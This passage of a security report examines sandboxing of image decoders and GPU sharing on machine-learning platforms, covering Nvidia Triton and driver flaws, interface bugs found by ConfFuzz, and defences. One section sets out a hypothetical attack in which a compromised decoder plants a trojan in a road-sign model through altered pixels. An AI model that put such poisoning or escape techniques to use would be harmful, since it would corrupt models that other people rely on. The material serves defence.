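Cloud companies often let several customers share a GPU, because one program rarely keeps it busy. Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024), in *Guardian*, compare the usual methods with their own:

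| Method | How customers share the GPU | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | One program runs at a time | Switching wastes time |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Programs run together in separate address spaces | An invalid access by one program can stop them all |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The hardware divides the GPU into fixed partitions | Capacity may sit idle, and changing the partitions means resetting the GPU |
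| Guardian | Programs run together, each fenced into its own region | 4–12% slower than unprotected programs |

Guardian masks addresses much as software fault isolation does on a CPU. It gives each customer one continuous region of GPU memory and adds two instructions to each read or write. It can add them to closed-source libraries because Nvidia ships those libraries with a portable, documented form of their GPU code. The average overhead for Caffe and PyTorch was 9 per cent. Programs that shared the GPU through Guardian still finished 37 per cent sooner than with time-sharing.

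Partitions and fences protect customers from one another, but a customer's own libraries and weights remain in the same region. If cuBLAS had an overflow, Guardian would stop it from reaching other customers' models but not the customer's own. Guardian's design also doesn't cover hardware attacks. Lin and colleagues expect GPUBreach to work under MPS and say its effect on MIG is unknown.

### Flaws in Nvidia's server and driver

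Nvidia's Triton Inference Server runs models from several frameworks to answer requests. (It is unrelated to the Triton language for writing GPU kernels.) Its own code has had many memory errors.

AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists several flaws in Triton Inference Server from August 2025, including two out-of-bounds writes in the part that runs Python models. Both could lead to code execution, which would have exposed the models, users' requests and any access keys on the server. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker read the server's memory without logging in. An attacker could combine it with other flaws to gain administrator rights.

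Another entry, from Intruder, shows that the channel between processes can be a weakness. Triton shares a region of ordinary memory with its Python models to exchange data. An attacker who found this region could corrupt it and crash the server.

The flaw closest to the decoder attacks is in DALI, Nvidia's library for preparing images and video, which can use the GPU. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24213* describes an out-of-bounds read in the component that connects DALI to Triton. The flaw has a severity of 8 out of 10, with possible results including leaked data, altered data and code execution. An attacker who ran code there could reach both the models and the GPU driver. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24266*, a use after free in Triton, lists only denial of service as a result. Nvidia was still repairing Triton in September 2026, when the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)*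 (2026) warned of flaws in versions up to 26.06.

A driver flaw can expose other customers too, because containers on one machine share the host's driver. On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider, announced that attackers had used flaws in Nvidia's GPU driver to break into containers and a *hypervisor*, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the attackers installed malware and that some customers' machines showed traces of outside communication. NHN had not confirmed any theft of personal data or named the flaws, so they may not have been memory errors.

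Nvidia's container toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, has had serious flaws that bounds checks would not have prevented. CVE-2024-0132, a timing flaw, and CVE-2025-23266, an unsafe search for files to load, could each let a malicious container take over its host.

### Keeping decoders away from the GPU

On Linux, a program reaches the GPU by opening device files and sending requests to the driver through them. A decoder that runs on the CPU doesn't need this access, so its sandbox can leave the device files out of its private file system, and its system-call filter can block `ioctl`, the call that carries most driver requests. The service should also start the decoder as a new program, without passing on any open files, because a copy of a process that already uses the GPU could inherit an open connection to the driver.

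An attacker who took over such a decoder couldn't start GPU kernels or exploit a driver flaw directly. The host can also resize every picture to a fixed shape before sending it to the GPU, which would have blocked the oversized input in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

A decoder that uses the GPU, as DALI can, needs access to the GPU driver. Running the decoder in its own process gives it a separate GPU address space, so an ordinary overflow on the GPU shouldn't reach the model's weights, but the driver remains exposed to attack. For untrusted files, a CPU decoder in a strict sandbox is safer, though it may be slower.

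The learning engine must keep its GPU access, and a sandbox on the CPU can't check what cuBLAS or FlashInfer does to the weights on the GPU.

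## What a sandbox does not stop

An attacker who takes over an image decoder in a strict sandbox, with no access to the network, the GPU or files, can still control the picture the decoder returns, and the platform will use that output.

### False pixels

According to Narayan and colleagues, an attacker who compromises a sandboxed image decoder in Firefox "could at worst change how images display". That is a minor problem in a browser. A machine-learning platform uses images to train models or make decisions, so altered pixels can do more harm there.

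The harm from a decoder returning the wrong picture depends on whose picture it is. Attackers who upload a photograph of a cat and make the decoder return a dog gain little, because they could have uploaded the dog, unless another program examines the same file. For example, a moderation tool with its own decoder might approve the cat, while the model receives a picture the tool would have rejected.

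A sandbox may not protect other people's pictures. Suppose a company trains a model to recognise road signs on a million photographs from the public, and ten worker processes decode 100,000 each. The 1,000th photograph that one worker opens is malicious and takes over that worker.

| How the company runs its workers | Other people's photographs the attacker can alter | Share of the training set |
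|---|---|---|
| Each worker decodes all of its 100,000 files | 99,000 | 9.9% |
| A new worker after every 1,000 files | At most 999 | 0.1% |
| A new worker for every file | None | 0% |

The attacker's code could add a small yellow square to every photograph of a speed-limit sign. If 2 per cent of the photographs show such a sign, the code would alter 1,980 of them. The decoder never handles the labels, so they stay correct, and the model may learn to associate yellow squares with speed limits. It might then mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign. The code would have to recognise speed-limit signs, which is easier if the photographs come from a public collection that the attacker has already sorted.

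With ordinary data poisoning, the attacker has to submit the altered photographs, which stay in the collection where someone may find them. Here the squares exist only in the decoded pixels, so anyone who opens the stored files sees normal road signs. The example is hypothetical, and training might not implant the trojan, but the sandbox would do nothing to prevent the attack.

A live service that reuses its workers has the same weakness, and so does FreePart's loading process, which contains the classmates' answer sheets. Narayan and colleagues accepted some of this risk in Firefox by letting images from the same website share a sandbox, because a separate one for every image added too much overhead.

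### Careless use of what comes back

A compromised library can also return false sizes, positions and addresses. If the program uses them without checking, the attacker may escape the sandbox through the program's own code.

*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) measures how common such mistakes are. It introduces ConfFuzz, a fuzzer that alters the data passing between a program and a library instead of the input file. While the program does an ordinary job, such as converting an image, ConfFuzz may substitute something an attacker might choose each time the library returns a value, changes shared data or calls back into the program. AddressSanitizer reports any resulting memory error, and ConfFuzz then identifies which alterations were needed to cause it.

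One study tested 25 programs and 36 interfaces in 39 combinations and identified 629 distinct flaws from 15,371 crashes. In 31 of the combinations, the library was the untrusted side, as it is with a sandboxed decoder. Those 31 had 379 of the flaws, and only three had none. The other 250 flaws were in the remaining eight combinations, where the library holds secrets and needs protection from the program.

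The results for image and video software include the following:

| Program | Untrusted library | Library functions tested | Distinct flaws | Flaws that allow an improper write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageMagick | libpng | 17 of 77 | 44 | 9 |
| ImageMagick | libtiff | 13 of 43 | 14 | 6 |
| ImageMagick | Ghostscript | 11 of 11 | 14 | 1 |
| FFmpeg | libavcodec | 19 of 60 | 20 | 12 |
| FFmpeg | libavformat | 10 of 19 | 9 | 1 |
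| Inkscape | libpng | 14 of 30 | 3 | 2 |

ConfFuzz tested ordinary programs without a sandbox, so the flaws it found are ones that would arise if a developer sandboxed the library and left the rest of the code unchanged. They aren't flaws in the programs as people normally use them. Many only crash the program, but 124 of the 379 allow an improper write, and in 105 of those the attacker can choose the address.

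The single write flaw in the Ghostscript row is enough to defeat the sandbox. ImageMagick gives Ghostscript a callback for reporting messages, and Ghostscript supplies the message, its length and the destination to which the callback copies it. An attacker who controls Ghostscript can therefore write anything anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, as often as necessary. Cali, which Bauer and Rossow tested on this pair, kept ImageMagick's function pointers out of the shared memory, but Ghostscript can still overwrite them through the callback.

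A compromised library can also attack the program that calls it through a function that looks harmless. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) describes one in libavcodec that returns the address of a text listing the library's build settings. FFmpeg reads the text without checking the address, so a compromised libavcodec could return an invalid address and crash FFmpeg.

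### Which interfaces are safer

Lefeuvre and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of functions in a library and the number of flaws left after sandboxing it. The complexity of the data mattered more. The web server Apache, for example, gives its add-on modules a record with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers. Sandboxing only a text-formatting library inside one such module, instead of the whole module, left 5.5 times fewer flaws.

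In the three combinations without flaws, data went only into the library. A decoder has to return data, but the developer can limit it to a width, a height and a block of pixels. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend that the program allocate the buffer itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on the library for the buffer's size or address.

They also recommend copying and checking the data before doing anything else, including reading the library's error code. About 42 per cent of the crashes needed more than one alteration. Often a false error code sent the program into rarely used code, which then used a second false value.

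Late checks also let bad data spread. In about a third of the combinations with an untrusted library, the false data crashed more than one component. For instance, curl passed an unchecked address and length from its HTTP/2 library to its encryption library. In a machine-learning platform, a false width could travel from the decoder through Python to a resizing function or a GPU kernel.

Shared memory adds a further problem, because the library can change a value after the program has checked it. Suppose the program and libjpeg share the current row number, and the program's 921,600-byte buffer holds rows 0 to 479:

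1. The program reads the row number, 479, and confirms that it is below 480.
2. Another thread in the sandbox changes the number to 5,000.
3. The program reads the number again to calculate where the row goes. It writes 5,000 × 1,920 = 9,600,000 bytes from the start of the buffer, about 8.7 million bytes past the end.

Firefox's original JPEG code read the row number twice in this way. Narayan and colleagues found many similar cases, some spread across several functions. ConfFuzz didn't test for these double reads, or for secrets that the program accidentally passes to the library, so its counts are too low even for the functions it tested.

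Most sandboxing tools leave the developer to write the checks at the interface between the program and the sandboxed library. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 systems in practical use. They credit RLBox, but not Cali or Google's Sandboxed API, with protecting this interface.

### What typed interfaces catch and miss

RLBox's tainted types force the developer to check returned values. In the Apache test, ConfFuzz found every flaw that RLBox's developers had dealt with, plus one that came from a different version of the library. This is good evidence that the types show developers where checks are needed.

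In *TYPEFLEXER*, Bhattar, Li and colleagues offer similar types for C and let programmers choose between full isolation and partial protection, which has less overhead. Their system confined the effects of 16 known vulnerabilities and slowed programs by 0 to 43.1 per cent. Its run-time check confirms that a pointer leads to the untrusted region but doesn't examine the data there.

Neither system can detect a plausible but false value. Suppose a compromised decoder reports an image of 640 by 480 pixels as 480 by 640. Both numbers are below any reasonable limit, and the picture takes 921,600 bytes either way. The program allocates the right amount of memory and writes within its bounds, but it splits the rows in the wrong places, so the model receives a scrambled picture. Swapping red and blue would be harder still to detect. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that a check can reject a number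 outside the permitted range but not a wrong number inside it.

CHERI has the same limit, because it checks pointers and not ordinary numbers.

### When the sandbox itself fails

Some sandboxes allow too much. An attacker in FreePart's loading process, which can open files, might not need an escape at all.

Other restrictions fail because they are part of the program they restrict. Ghostscript, which converts PostScript and PDF documents, has a built-in safe mode meant to stop documents from running commands or reaching files. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-125396, a use after free in the code that loads fonts, lets a malicious document switch this mode off. In November the security company pwn.ai used the flaw to run commands on servers through about ten common applications. The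 flaw is rated 8.5 out of 10 for severity, and there were no reports of attacks.

Ghostscript's safe mode consists of checks in its own process, where a memory error can disable them. The operating system enforces a system-call filter from outside the process, so a filter that stopped Ghostscript from starting other programs should have blocked pwn.ai's commands even with safe mode off. The commands ran under a low-privilege account, which limited the damage.

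Machine-learning services can be exposed to this flaw without using PostScript. Pillow and ImageMagick recognise a PostScript file by its contents and can pass it to Ghostscript even if its name ends in .png or .jpg. Ghostscript's developers fixed the flaw on 8 September, but in mid-November Debian 12 still had a vulnerable version. As with FFmpeg in vLLM, updating the operating system doesn't fix a copy of Ghostscript inside a container image.

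Stronger hardware doesn't rule out escapes either. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) describes four fairly simple ways for a malicious library to leave its sandbox on two operating systems built for CHERI. The library could obtain capabilities it should not have had and use them to read parts of the main program and other libraries. The processor enforced the capabilities correctly, but the software had granted too many.

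Nearly every design in the earlier sections also depends on the operating system's kernel. Ahad and colleagues state this as an assumption of FreePart. A kernel flaw that an attacker can reach through a permitted system call may expose the whole machine, so keeping the list of permitted calls short protects the kernel as well as the program.

Information can also leak through timing. Suppose a shared worker has received another user's access key, and the service returns only a label for each picture. The attacker's code could return the label quickly to signal a 0 and slowly to signal a 1, leaking a 128-bit key in 128 uploads, or somewhat more if the timing is noisy. Returning every label after the same delay would prevent this, but every user would have to wait as long as the slowest picture takes. A fresh worker is a better defence because it never receives anyone else's data.

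Spectre attacks are harder to prevent, particularly when the library and the program share a process. TypeFlexer's guarantees exclude them, as RLBox's do.

### Defences and their costs

Besides limiting lengths and dimensions, the program can sometimes compare them with the file itself. A PNG file stores its width and height at a fixed position near the start, so the program can read them without the decoder and detect a swap. These strict checks take almost no computing time, so their main drawback is the work they require from the developer.

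AI can help write the checks, but it needs to be told which side of the sandbox boundary is untrusted. Hu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, to repair one Apache flaw ten times. It put the check in the best place twice. Five times it put the check inside the sandbox, where an attacker who controls the library can skip it. When their system described the boundary in the request, the check was in the right place every time. Even then the repair was incomplete, because it could reject an invalid address but not a valid one that led to corrupted data.

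Starting a fresh worker for each file is the most effective defence against a compromised worker altering other people's pictures, and it adds about 2.6 milliseconds per image by the earlier estimate. The program also needs to limit how long it waits for a worker, since a compromised one may never respond.

**Fewer formats.** A service that needs only JPEG and PNG can tell Pillow so:

```python
image = Image.open(upload, formats=["JPEG", "PNG"])
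```

Pillow then rejects a PostScript file whatever its name, and never starts Ghostscript. This adds no computing time, but people have to convert pictures in other formats first.

A platform can decode each file twice, in separate sandboxes and with unrelated decoders, and compare the pixels. An attacker would then have to take over both decoders with one file and make them return the same false image. The comparison can also catch ordinary rendering faults. The photograph in which OpenCV missed a face looked normal in Google Photos, so a second decoder might have revealed the problem.

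The decoders being compared have to be independent. Pillow and OpenCV normally aren't for JPEG files, because their Python packages both use libjpeg-turbo. The comparison also has to ignore small differences, because correct JPEG decoders can round differently. If it ignores differences of up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, an attacker can change every pixel by that much undetected, which is sometimes enough for an adversarial example. PNG decoders should agree exactly, so comparing them doesn't require this tolerance.

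Comparing every picture takes a lot of processing. For the training run with 10,000 images a second, each 1.7 MB when decoded, the second decoding would occupy about 26 processor cores, the extra crossings 3.5 and the comparison about 7. Checking a random 1 per cent would take less than half a core. In the road-sign example, the sample would contain about 20 of the 1,980 altered photographs, and the chance of missing all of them is less than one in 400 million. The program must choose the sample after the worker has returned its pixels, or the attacker's code could return correct pixels whenever a picture was going to be checked. Sampling is a poor defence for a live service, where the attacker may need to alter only one picture.

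### Whether sandboxing only moves the problem

A sandbox may only replace flaws in the library with flaws in the interface. ConfFuzz supports this for sandboxes that developers add without changing the program, where it found at least one flaw in 28 of the 31 combinations with an untrusted library. Such a sandbox may stop attacks written for the original program, but an attacker who studies the new boundary could still get past it.

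Checks greatly reduce the amount of code that has to be correct. The six libraries that Narayan and colleagues sandboxed needed 35 different checks of at most four lines each, or at most 140 lines in total. dav1d alone has 50,000 lines of C and 250,000 of assembly, and FFmpeg has 1.5 million lines of C. The sandbox's own code also has to be correct, but many libraries can share it. The kernel is much larger, but the platform already depended on it without a sandbox.

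A sandbox also means the attacker needs more flaws. The attack on vLLM needed two, an address leak and a heap overflow. If vLLM had decoded each file in a new, strictly filtered process, the leaked address would have been out of date by the next upload. An attacker who got past that would have controlled a process containing only their own file. To reach another user's request, they would have needed a third flaw, in the checks, the sandbox or the kernel.

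AI will probably make that third flaw easier to find, as it has with decoder flaws. But a developer can review 140 lines of checks in a day, which nobody can do with FFmpeg.
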